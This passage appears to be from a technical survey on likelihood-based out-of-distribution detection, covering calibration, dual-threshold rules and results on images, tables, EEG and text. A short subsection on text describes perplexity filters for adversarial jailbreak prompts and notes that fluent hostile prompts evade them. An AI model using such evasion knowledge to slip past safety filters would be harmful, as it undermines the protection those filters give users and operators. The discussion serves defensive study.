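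The false alarm rate rises quickly as tests are added. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes a filter that accepts an input only if it passes three detectors, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate. The filter's combined rate could be as high as 15 percent, and would be 14.3 percent if the detectors were independent.

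### The price of a second limit

Suppose in-distribution log-likelihoods follow a normal distribution, and outlier log-likelihoods have the same spread but a mean two standard deviations lower or higher. The table compares three rules, each with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Limits are in standard deviations from the in-distribution mean.

| Rule | Detected, outliers two below | Detected, outliers two above |
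|---|---|---|
| Reject below −1.64 | 64% | 0.01% |
| Reject below −1.96 or above 1.96 | 52% | 52% |
| Reject below −1.75 or above 2.33 | 60% | 37% |

In the first row, the limit is 0.36 standard deviations above the mean of the low-scoring outliers, so 64 percent of them fall below it. The symmetric rule lowers this limit to −1.96, almost exactly their mean, and catches about half of them, but it also catches about half of the high-scoring outliers, nearly all of which the one-sided rule misses. It catches more outliers in total than the one-sided rule if at least about 19 percent of them score high. The third rule allows a false-alarm rate of 4 percent for low likelihoods and 1 percent for high ones, which suits a user who expects mostly low-scoring outliers.

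The same problem arises with two different statistics. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, explain why no test is best against every kind of outlier. If the statistics are independent and normal, and the outliers' means are known, the best test under the Neyman–Pearson lemma weights each statistic by how far the outliers' mean differs from the in-distribution mean, so different outliers call for different weights. A single statistic that outliers always lower avoids this problem, because the best threshold is the same however far they lower it.

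This table compares three rules that use two independent statistics. Each rule has a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. The outliers average two standard deviations below the inlier mean on one statistic or both.

| Rule | Low on the first statistic only | Low on both |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the first statistic | 64% | 64% |
| Separate thresholds, 2.5 percent each | 53% | 77% |
| Threshold on the sum | 41% | 88% |

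Separate thresholds are neither the best nor the worst choice for any case in this table. If outliers were low only on the second statistic, a threshold on the first alone would catch 5 percent of them, while separate thresholds would catch 53 percent.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any score into a test with a known average false alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use the following definition, where low scores $s$ are suspicious and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are held-out in-distribution inputs:

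$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\,\}}{n+1}.$$

The test rejects $x$ if $\hat p(x) \le \alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ for a new in-distribution input. This guarantee requires only that the new input and the held-out ones be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Barring ties, the new input's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, which gives the bound. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the scores' distribution or on how well the model fits.

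With 1,000 held-out inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the test rejects any input that scores below the 50th lowest held-out score. This threshold gives an average false alarm rate of 50/1,001, or 4.995 percent, while the 51st lowest score, used as a threshold earlier, gives 51/1,001, or 5.09 percent. With fewer than 19 held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05, so the test never rejects anything.

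The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, so the false alarm rate with any one set may be above the target. Bates and colleagues explain that, for continuous scores, the actual rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5 percent target, the rate is between about 3.7 and 6.4 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets, and above 6 percent for about 8 percent of them. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises earlier conformal detectors for offering only the average guarantee.

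Reehorst and Schniter use the beta distribution to find the largest p-value cutoff that keeps the actual false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. For a 5 percent limit, this stricter cutoff lowers the average false alarm rate to about 2.0 percent with 100 held-out inputs, 4.1 percent with 1,000 and 4.7 percent with 10,000. In the normal example, the one-sided test would catch about 48, 60 and 63 percent of the low-scoring outliers, instead of 64 percent.

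Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability, they are valid at every cutoff at once. With 1,000 held-out inputs and 90 percent confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. It lets a user change the cutoff later without losing the guarantee, but it too reduces detection.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration controls the false alarm rate but does not guarantee any detection rate. A random score calibrated to a 5 percent false alarm rate would catch only 5 percent of outliers. A conformal threshold on the likelihood from a flow trained on CIFAR-10 would also have the intended false alarm rate, but it would miss nearly all images of house numbers.

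*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a conformal threshold on artificial data. With 250 to 2,500 calibration inputs and a 5 percent target, the false alarm rate was between 4.9 and 5.2 percent. Across targets of 1, 5 and 10 percent, the test rejected between 93.6 and 99.8 percent of points outside the permitted region. Calibration explains why the false alarm rate was close to its target, but the share of outside points rejected depends on the score and on where those points lie.

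Exchangeability fails when the in-distribution inputs change after calibration, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner. If the change lowers all log-likelihoods by half a standard deviation, the one-sided 5 percent test in the normal example will reject 12.6 percent of ordinary inputs and the symmetric test 7.9 percent. Recalibrating on recent inputs would correct this if they were all in-distribution. But a rise in low scores could also come from outliers, and recalibrating on those would make the detector accept them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that it is impossible to tell drift from contamination using unlabelled data, so someone has to check at least some of the recent inputs.

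Tests of many inputs against the same calibration set are not independent. If the held-out scores happen to be unusually high, every new input gets a p-value that is too low. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence makes Fisher's method invalid for combining the p-values of a large batch. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a nominal 5 percent test would wrongly reject a batch with no outliers about 20.5 percent of the time.

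The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of rejections that are mistakes, remains valid despite the dependence. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $k\alpha/m$, then rejects the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. This addresses the earlier problem of a stream with rare outliers, where about six rejections in seven were false alarms. But the procedure needs a large calibration set. With 10,000 inputs, a 5 percent limit and 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so the procedure rejects either no inputs or at least 200. If only 100 inputs are outliers, it will almost certainly reject none. With 10,000 calibration inputs, it can reject as few as 20.

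Bergamin and colleagues applied the procedure to their combined p-values after mixing in-distribution and outlier test sets, so outliers were plentiful. The procedure worked as intended for the models trained on FashionMNIST, where the statistics separated the datasets well. For the CIFAR-10 models, it kept errors below the chosen limit only when that limit was fairly high.

### Calibrating two statistics together

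Bonferroni's method divides the permitted false alarm rate between the tests. With two conformal p-values and a 5 percent limit, it rejects an input if either p-value is at most 0.025. The average false alarm rate is then at most 5 percent, no matter how the statistics depend on each other. The shares can be unequal, as long as the user chooses them in advance and they add up to 5 percent.

The method wastes some of the permitted rate if the two tests often reject the same in-distribution inputs. If half the inputs that fail one test also fail the other, the combined rate is 2.5 + 2.5 − 1.25, or 3.75 percent. Joint calibration recovers the unused 1.25 percent:

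1. Divide the held-out inputs into two groups.
2. Use the first group to turn an input's likelihood and LID into two p-values.
3. Find the smaller p-value for each input in the second group and for the new input.
4. Treat that number as a single score, and compute the new input's conformal p-value from the second group.
5. Reject the new input if the result is at most 0.05.

This loosens both thresholds until together they reject nearly the full 5 percent of ordinary images. Reusing the first group in step 4 would break exchangeability, because those inputs helped define the score. If likelihood and LID seldom reject the same ordinary images, joint calibration will gain little over Bonferroni's method. Joint calibration also works with other combinations, such as Fisher's, but it can't show which one will catch the most outliers.

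Reehorst and Schniter compared several combinations at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. They combined 24 scores from neural networks trained on images and class labels, so the results concern the combining rules and not density models. They set each threshold using the in-distribution test images, which fixes the false alarm rate in the test but is not possible before deployment. These are the percentages of outliers detected:

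| In-distribution | Outliers | Bonferroni | Fisher | Reehorst and Schniter's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 54.4 | 54.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |

Bonferroni's method uses only the smallest of the 24 p-values, so it misses inputs that are slightly unusual on many scores. This disadvantage should be smaller with only two statistics. Reehorst and Schniter's own test converts each score to a value that is standard normal for in-distribution inputs. A value of −2 adds 2 to the evidence against an input, while a value of +2 subtracts only about 0.5, so normal-looking scores can't easily cancel out a suspicious one.

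In a harder experiment, one class of CIFAR-10 served as the outliers and the other nine as the in-distribution data. At a false alarm rate of 25 percent, Bonferroni's and Fisher's methods both detected 73.3 percent of outliers on average, and Reehorst and Schniter's test detected 75.2 percent. Their test detected 80.3 percent when it used only four of the 24 scores, but a user without examples of outliers can't know which scores to leave out.

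These experiments also show that a test with a high AUROC can miss many outliers at a low false alarm rate. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, Reehorst and Schniter's test had an AUROC of 0.906 but missed almost half of the outliers at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

### The AUROC of a dual-threshold rule

Barring ties, each false alarm rate corresponds to one threshold when there is only one to set, but many pairs of thresholds have the same false alarm rate and different detection rates. For example, a user who accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate could set the thresholds so that the false alarms all come from the likelihood threshold, all come from the LID threshold, or are split between them in any proportion.

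Kamkari and colleagues evaluate the two-threshold rule using only the best pairs of thresholds. They sample 500,000 of more than a billion possible pairs and compute each pair's false alarm and detection rates. They then discard any pair that another beats on both rates and measure the area under the frontier that the remaining pairs form. The detection rates come from the outliers in the experiment, so the choice of thresholds depends on labels that a deployed detector would not have. A single-threshold AUROC also uses labels, but only to measure how many outliers are detected at each threshold.

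Their ablation tests the statistics separately and shows how much this choice matters. The AUROCs below for LID and for both thresholds come from that ablation, and those for likelihood come from the main comparison.

| Model | Trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | LID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Flow | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
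| Flow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Flow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.240 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Diffusion | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Diffusion | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.005 | 0.996 |

In every row, the AUROC for both thresholds together equals the better of the two separate results to three decimal places. A likelihood threshold below every score in the data rejects nothing, which leaves only the LID test, and an LID threshold of zero leaves only the likelihood test. The possible pairs therefore include every single-threshold test on either statistic, so the area under the exact frontier can't be smaller than the area for either test alone. These results show that the right statistic detects the outliers in each case, but they don't show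 that using both at once detects more.

Kamkari and colleagues correctly conclude from the ablation that LID alone is not enough. They also tried pairing the likelihood with the length of its gradient instead of LID. For the flow, that pair had AUROCs of 0.983 for MNIST against FashionMNIST and 0.962 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, below the 1.000 and 0.987 of the likelihood alone. An exact frontier could not do worse than the likelihood alone, so sampling the threshold pairs probably lowered the AUROC by up to about 0.02 here. They acknowledge that sampling can underestimate the area, but report that the estimate converges quickly.

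The ablation covers only these four dataset pairs. Kamkari and colleagues give no result for LID alone on the CIFAR-10 flow against CelebA, so the improvement over the likelihood could come from LID alone or from combining the two.

They also give no detection rates for thresholds fixed in advance. A rough estimate is possible if each statistic is normal, with the same spread for in-distribution inputs and outliers. An AUROC of 0.936 then corresponds to means 2.15 standard deviations apart. With the CIFAR-10 flow, LID catches about 69 percent of house numbers if it is allowed the full false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If it is allowed 2.5 percent, it catches about 58 percent, and the likelihood test adds almost nothing. With the SVHN flow and CIFAR-10 as outliers, halving the likelihood test's false-alarm rate lowers detection from about 93 to 88 percent. With an equal split, the two tests would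 still detect many outliers on both pairs, but fewer than the AUROCs suggest.

Nalisnick and colleagues fixed their typicality thresholds in advance, using only in-distribution data, so their detection rates are closer to what a user would get.

Javid and colleagues avoid two thresholds by standardising their two diffusion statistics on in-distribution data and adding them with a weight $\gamma$, which they choose without using outliers. This gives one score, so its AUROC does not depend on choosing threshold pairs with outlier labels. To decide which layer of the network to measure, they rotate or flip the in-distribution images and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates the originals from the altered copies. The altered copies stand in for outliers, but real outliers may affect a different layer.

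### Computing costs

The typicality test needs one likelihood per input and almost no further computation. The kernel tests that Nalisnick and colleagues used for comparison need much more computation. Maximum mean discrepancy compares each new batch with stored training data, and the Stein test's computation grows with the square of the batch size.

For a flow, estimating LID takes far more computation than evaluating the likelihood. Coupling layers are designed largely to avoid working with the full Jacobian, but the LID estimate needs the full matrix and its singular values. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the Jacobian has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Standard automatic differentiation computes it one row or column at a time, which requires 3,072 passes through the network. Finding the singular values then takes on the order of $3{,}072^3$, or 29 billion, operations.

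The diffusion version needs more score evaluations than the image has dimensions, which means at least 3,073 for the same image. The likelihood is already slow to compute, since it takes 625 estimates of the local change in volume per image. At the speeds measured in the later FLIPD experiments, calibrating an LID threshold on 1,000 held-out colour images would take three hours with the matrix-rank method and about two minutes with FLIPD.

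The dual-threshold rule requires no extra training. Kamkari and colleagues trained each flow in 7 hours on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, and each diffusion model in 4 hours on average. For the background ratio, they had to train a second flow of the same kind, and the method computes two likelihoods for each test input. Compression needs no second model, and an ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one model.

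The gradient statistic of Bergamin and colleagues also works with an existing model, but it needs a separate gradient for each input. Training software normally averages gradients over a batch, so they processed examples one at a time, including the training examples they used to estimate the Fisher matrix. They tried two other classical statistics that require refitting the model to the test input, but abandoned both because a few steps of training on a single image gave unstable results.

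| Detector | Preparation after training the main model | Work for each colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Likelihoods of training and held-out data | One likelihood |
| Dual threshold, flow | Calibrating the singular-value cutoff and both thresholds | One likelihood, a 3,072 × 3,072 Jacobian and its singular values |
| Dual threshold, diffusion | The same | One likelihood, at least 3,073 score evaluations and the singular values |
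| Compression | Calibrating the threshold | One likelihood and one compressed file |
| Background ratio | Training a second model | Two likelihoods |
| Gradient statistic | A gradient for each training example used | One gradient |
| Likelihood regret | Calibrating the threshold | Refitting the encoder and two likelihood estimates |

Javid and colleagues report that their diffusion detector runs more than 30 times faster than EigenScore, the strongest competitor in their main comparison.

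## Results on tables, brain recordings, text and learned features

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from images of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels. In other kinds of data, outliers may not be simpler than the training data, and neighbouring values may not predict each other. A plain likelihood threshold may then work well enough that a second test only adds false alarms.

### Tables

In a table, each row describes one case and each column one feature, such as a patient's age or a payment amount. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested likelihood on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly detection tasks. Their density model was NICE, an early normalizing flow whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them. They trained it on half of each dataset's normal rows and tested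 it on the other half and all the anomalies.

The single-threshold test had a mean AUROC of 0.858, while the best of the 13 other detectors tried reached 0.836. The test's AUROC fell below 0.6 on five datasets and below 0.5 on only one of them, yeast (0.465). Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings to maximise its mean AUROC on these same datasets, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. But this choice made little difference for the flow, since choosing its settings separately for each dataset would have raised its mean AUROC by only 0.012, compared with 0.023 to 0.112 for six of the other neural detectors.

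A low AUROC can also mean that a dataset is hard for every detector. To exclude such datasets, Kim and colleagues define a reversed case by comparison with $k$ other detectors. If the likelihood has $\text{AUROC}_0$ and the others have $\text{AUROC}_1, \dots, \text{AUROC}_k$, two conditions must hold:

$$\frac{\#\{\,i : \text{AUROC}_i > \text{AUROC}_0\,\}}{k} > \beta, \qquad \min_{i:\,\text{AUROC}_i > \text{AUROC}_0} \left(\text{AUROC}_i - \text{AUROC}_0\right) > \gamma.$$

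So most of the other detectors must do better, and the weakest of these must do better by a clear margin. CIFAR-10 against SVHN qualifies easily. No table qualified for any combination of $\beta$ from 8/13 to 12/13 and $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6.

This definition measures how far the likelihood trails other detectors, not whether its ranking is reversed. Yeast does not qualify because only 7 of the 13 detectors beat the flow there, one of them by 0.0002. As $\gamma$ is lowered, the first dataset to qualify is Lymphography, where the flow's AUROC is 0.975. Only one of the 47 AUROCs is below 0.5, which is better evidence that reversals are rare in these tables.

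The typicality test did worse than the likelihood. Its mean AUROC was 0.818, and it ranked ninth or lower among the 14 detectors on 30 percent of the datasets, compared with 6 percent for the likelihood. On every dataset except yeast, it did about as well as the likelihood or noticeably worse. Most anomalies in these datasets have low likelihoods, so adding an upper limit on the likelihood helps little.

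Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between tables and images. The first is that images have more dimensions. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the coordinates are independent and each gives outliers a small average advantage in log-likelihood, the total advantage grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With more coordinates, outliers therefore receive higher likelihoods than inliers more consistently.

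They checked this by compressing images to a smaller number of roughly independent components before training a flow. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. For CelebA against SVHN, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. When the datasets were swapped, detection got worse as the number of components fell.

But even with 30 components, the ranking was reversed. In the earlier example of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the AUROC is already 0.30 with one coordinate, 0.20 with two and 0.02 with ten, so low dimension does little to prevent the reversal. Many tables have at least ten features, so anomalies in tables are probably just less likely than house numbers to lie in the middle of the normal data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of anomaly may contribute to their result.

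Their second explanation is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels, so a flow has fewer local patterns to use. They measure this by dividing a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features. The ratio is 0.4 percent for CIFAR-10 and at most 2 percent for the four image datasets they list, but between 39 and 81 percent for four example tables. They also report that the ratio was below 50 percent for 82 percent of the tables where the flow ranked third or lower. That figure means little without the same figure for the tables where the flow ranked first or second.

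The results may not extend to genetic data, where tens of thousands of closely related measurements make a table more like an image.

### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained continuous flows on two hospital collections, TUAB (more than 2,300 participants) and CAUEEG (1,122 participants). Each input was two seconds of signal from 19 electrodes at 100 measurements per second, which gives 3,800 values, slightly more than in a CIFAR-10 image.

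They created outliers by altering test recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a hospital. For example, a recording made at 200 measurements per second looks stretched and smoothed to a model that expects 100. A low-pass filter removes fast activity and also smooths the signal, while a high-pass filter removes slow activity. Shuffling assigns signals to the wrong electrodes, and re-referencing measures the voltages relative to a different point. These are some of the AUROCs on TUAB:

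| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at 125 per second | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
| Recorded at 200 per second | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Low-pass filter at 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| High-pass filter at 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| A tenth of electrodes shuffled | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
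| All electrodes shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Re-referenced to one electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

Smoothed recordings get higher likelihoods than unaltered ones, just as plain images get higher likelihoods than detailed ones. Among the unaltered recordings, completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods, and segments with large artefacts had the lowest. As Bomatter and Gouk enlarged the training set, the likelihood test got worse at detecting recordings sampled 200 times per second, while the other three tests generally improved.

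The typicality test corrects the reversal but loses some accuracy on shuffled and re-referenced recordings, whose likelihoods are too low. Over all 15 alterations in the benchmark, the likelihood averages 0.52 on TUAB, typicality 0.69, density of states 0.71, and SITN, which tests whether a flow's latent vector looks like noise, 0.90. On CAUEEG the averages are 0.51, 0.74, 0.84 and 0.91, in the same order. Density of states, which looks at the separate terms of the likelihood, improved on typicality by only 0.02 on TUAB but by 0.10 on CAUEEG.

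Bomatter and Gouk also measured how rejection affects a classifier that labels TUAB recordings as normal or abnormal. The classifier's accuracy was 80.5 percent on ordinary recordings and 67.5 percent on an equal mixture of ordinary recordings and copies altered to look as if they had been sampled 200 times per second. With its threshold set in advance for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, SITN rejected 1.5 percent of the ordinary recordings and about 99 percent of the altered ones. This brought accuracy on the remaining recordings back up to 80.7 percent.

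Adding a second threshold, on the classifier's confidence, raised accuracy on the mixture to 84.1 percent. The confidence threshold alone reached 69.3 percent, because the classifier was often confident about altered recordings. Together, the two thresholds rejected 13.1 percent of ordinary recordings, many of them familiar but difficult to classify.

These alterations are artificial, and differences between real hospitals may be subtler. With models trained on TUAB, neither density of states nor SITN could distinguish CAUEEG recordings from new TUAB ones (AUROCs below 0.55). It isn't clear that they should, since the two collections may contain similar patients.

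### Text

Longer texts are less probable under a language model, because each token multiplies the probability by a factor below one. Detectors therefore often use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Suppose a 10-token request has a log-likelihood of −40 and a 100-token request has −300. The longer one is far less probable, but its perplexity is $e^3 \approx 20$, compared with $e^4 \approx 55$ for the shorter one.

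Perplexity filters are designed to detect hostile prompts that contain strings of characters chosen by an automatic search. Alon and Kamfonas, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), found that such prompts had very high perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model. High perplexity means low likelihood, so the original single-threshold test catches these prompts. But many kinds of ordinary prompt also had high perplexity, which caused false alarms. They trained a classifier on perplexity and the number of tokens, which removed most of the false alarms and still detected most of the attacks in their test set.

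Length is informative partly because the average negative log-likelihood varies more across short texts. If ordinary tokens are independent, with a mean negative log-likelihood of 3.5 nats and a standard deviation of 3, a filter that rejects averages above 4.5 would reject about 15 percent of 10-token prompts but only 0.04 percent of 100-token prompts. A limit that depends on length can even out these rates, but Alon and Kamfonas needed examples of attacks to train their classifier.

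A long ordinary passage can also hide a short strange one. If 180 tokens average 3 nats and 20 tokens average 8, the whole prompt averages 3.5 and looks normal. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also measured perplexity in separate windows of the prompt. A 20-token window over the strange passage would average 8 nats, a perplexity of about 3,000. Because any one window can trigger a false alarm, the limit must be higher to keep the same false alarm rate. Neither version detects hostile prompts in fluent language, because their perplexity is ordinary.

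To detect requests outside a specialised model's subject, a detector can compare the model with the general model from which it was fine-tuned:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

Suppose a model fine-tuned on medical questions gives a stock phrase a log-likelihood of −19 and a medical question −45, while the base model gives them −20 and −60. The fine-tuned model's likelihood alone makes the stock phrase look more familiar, but the log-likelihood ratio between the two models is 1 for the phrase and 15 for the question. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports that this ratio detects out-of-distribution text well, including questions outside the scope of a question-answering system. The base model is already available, so the method requires a second evaluation but no extra training.

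### Density models on learned features

A detector can model the features that a pretrained network, the encoder, computes from pixels or tokens, rather than the pixels or tokens themselves. An encoder typically turns an image into several hundred numbers that reflect the image's content more than its texture. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the features of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The model's likelihood alone separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.933, whereas Kamkari and colleagues' diffusion model of pixels had reached 0.064.

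Their results were much worse on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes. The AUROC was 0.522 against similar photographs and 0.638 against less similar ones. A simple Gaussian that ignored correlations between the features reached 0.709 and 0.772, so the features contained information that the diffusion model missed. Järve and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or poorly trained.

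Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, got better results with the same basic design. They used the full ImageNet as the in-distribution data and four other photograph collections as outliers. They compared the likelihood with two older detectors, one based on the distance to the nearest training examples and one, called residual, on how far the features lie outside the main directions of variation. These are average AUROCs over the four collections:

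| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| MAE, trained without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

The choice of encoder matters about ten times as much as the choice of detector. All three detectors did worse than guessing with MAE features on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images, so its features may retain more of the local detail that misleads pixel models. With the best encoder, the likelihood detected about 77 percent of outliers at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

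Detection also depends on the kind of images the encoder was trained on. When Ding and colleagues used healthy tissue as the in-distribution data and tumours as outliers, the likelihood scored 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images but 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares a one-sided test with a form of typicality test on the same features. The first fits a single Gaussian and measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from its centre, $(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$, where $z$ is the feature vector, $\mu$ the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance. This equals −2 times the Gaussian's log-density, apart from a constant, so the test is a likelihood test with a single threshold. The second uses a small diffusion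 model to compute the squared length of the score divided by the local curvature of the log-density, and rejects values that are unusually high or low.

They tested both on images and text. CLINC150 contains requests to a digital assistant, and its outliers are requests the assistant does not support. SST contains film reviews, and its outliers are text from other sources. Qwen3 and BERT are language models, and DINOv3 is an image encoder. The ImageNet-200 rows average over two sets of similar photographs.

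| Encoder | In-distribution | Outliers | Gaussian | Score-curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DINOv3, large | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| DINOv3, small | ImageNet-200 | Similar photographs | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3, large | ImageNet-200 | Similar photographs | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| BERT | CLINC150 | Unsupported requests | 0.791 | 0.815 |
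| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | CLINC150 | Unsupported requests | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| BERT | SST | Other text | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | SST | Other text | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | SST | Other text | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The large image encoder separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the pair on which density of states scored only 0.571 with pixels. The typicality-style test matches the plain Gaussian with the largest encoders, and either can score higher with smaller ones. On a language model's features, the diffusion test adds about 5.4 milliseconds per request, fast enough to reject a request before the model starts to answer.

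These comparisons give little reason to add a second statistic when the encoder is good. They don't rule out a benefit, because Barkley and colleagues tested the two statistics separately and never combined them. Järve and colleagues found that the density of the latent vector alone did better than the full likelihood on ImageNet-200 (0.591 versus 0.522 against similar photographs) but slightly worse on CIFAR-100. The two quantities evidently make different errors, so a joint test might improve detection.

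The encoders were also trained on far more than the in-distribution data. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, and many of the benchmark's outliers may resemble some of them. The comparison with pixel models trained only on CIFAR-10 is therefore uneven, though this hardly matters to a user who already has such an encoder.

Features can also hide or reverse a difference that is obvious in the raw data. In the EEG benchmark, Bomatter and Gouk measured Mahalanobis distances in the features of a classifier trained on TUAB. The AUROC was 0.541 for recordings with a 15 Hz low-pass filter and 0.285 for those with an 8 Hz high-pass filter. SITN, which works on the recordings themselves, scored 0.990 and 0.872. Training a classifier doesn't ensure that its features keep information the task doesn't require, and no density model can recover that information once it is lost.

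### When a correction pays

A correction can help only when outliers are relatively simple, so its value depends on how often such outliers occur. The EEG results allow a rough estimate of how common they must be. Against a mixture of outliers, a test's AUROC is the weighted average of its AUROCs against each kind. On TUAB, typicality's AUROC is 0.673 higher than the likelihood's on recordings made at 200 samples per second and 0.097 lower on fully shuffled ones. If only these two faults occurred, typicality would have the higher AUROC when more than about 13 percent of faulty recordings had the sampling-rate fault. In most of the tables, anomalies had low likelihoods, and the typicality test lowered AUROC by 0.039 on average.

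Dimension mainly affects how severe a reversal is, so an upper limit on the likelihood can help more when the data has thousands of values per example. High dimension does not harm detection when the outliers are more complex than the training data.

Changing the representation can remove the need for a correction, because outliers that are simple in pixels may not be simple in an encoder's features. This is the better choice when the outliers differ in content and a suitable encoder exists. A test on the raw data is safer for faults in the signal, such as a wrong sampling rate.

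## What a second statistic cannot detect

Likelihood-based detectors reduce an input with thousands of values to one or a few numbers. Very different inputs can share those numbers, and then no thresholds can separate them. Some of these failures would remain even with a perfect density model.

### Outliers with ordinary scores

Zhang and colleagues prove that for every statistic $\phi$ there are outlier distributions on which a test of single inputs only guesses. The statistic may use exact knowledge of the in-distribution $P$, so a better model does not help. The proof builds such a distribution $Q$ in two steps:

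1. Draw a value of $\phi$ with the same probabilities as under $P$.
2. Draw an input from among those with that value, but in different proportions. For example, choose some of these inputs, halve their probability relative to the others, and rescale.

The outlier distribution $Q$ differs from the in-distribution $P$, but the statistic $\phi$ has the same distribution under both. A test based on $\phi$ therefore rejects outliers exactly as often as in-distribution inputs, whichever values of $\phi$ it rejects, and its AUROC is 0.5. Such a $Q$ exists as long as $\phi$ doesn't determine the input completely.

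Suppose $P$ is uniform over 1,000 images. A faulty source that repeatedly sends one of them produces the same likelihoods as $P$, so a test that uses only likelihoods cannot detect the fault. Missing it may seem harmless, since the repeated image is an ordinary input. Dauncey and colleagues respond to the proof by restricting the task to outliers that differ in meaning from the training data.

But outliers can also have the same likelihoods under $P$ as samples from $P$. Zhang and colleagues take a standard Gaussian in two dimensions as $P$ and construct two outlier distributions from its samples. For the folded distribution, they flip the sign of $x_2$ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. For the diagonal distribution, they move each sample to the line $x_1 = x_2$ without changing its distance from the centre. The point (3, −1) becomes (3, 1) in the folded distribution and $(\sqrt{5},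 \sqrt{5})$ in the diagonal one. All three points have a squared distance of 10 from the centre and a log-density of −6.84 under $P$.

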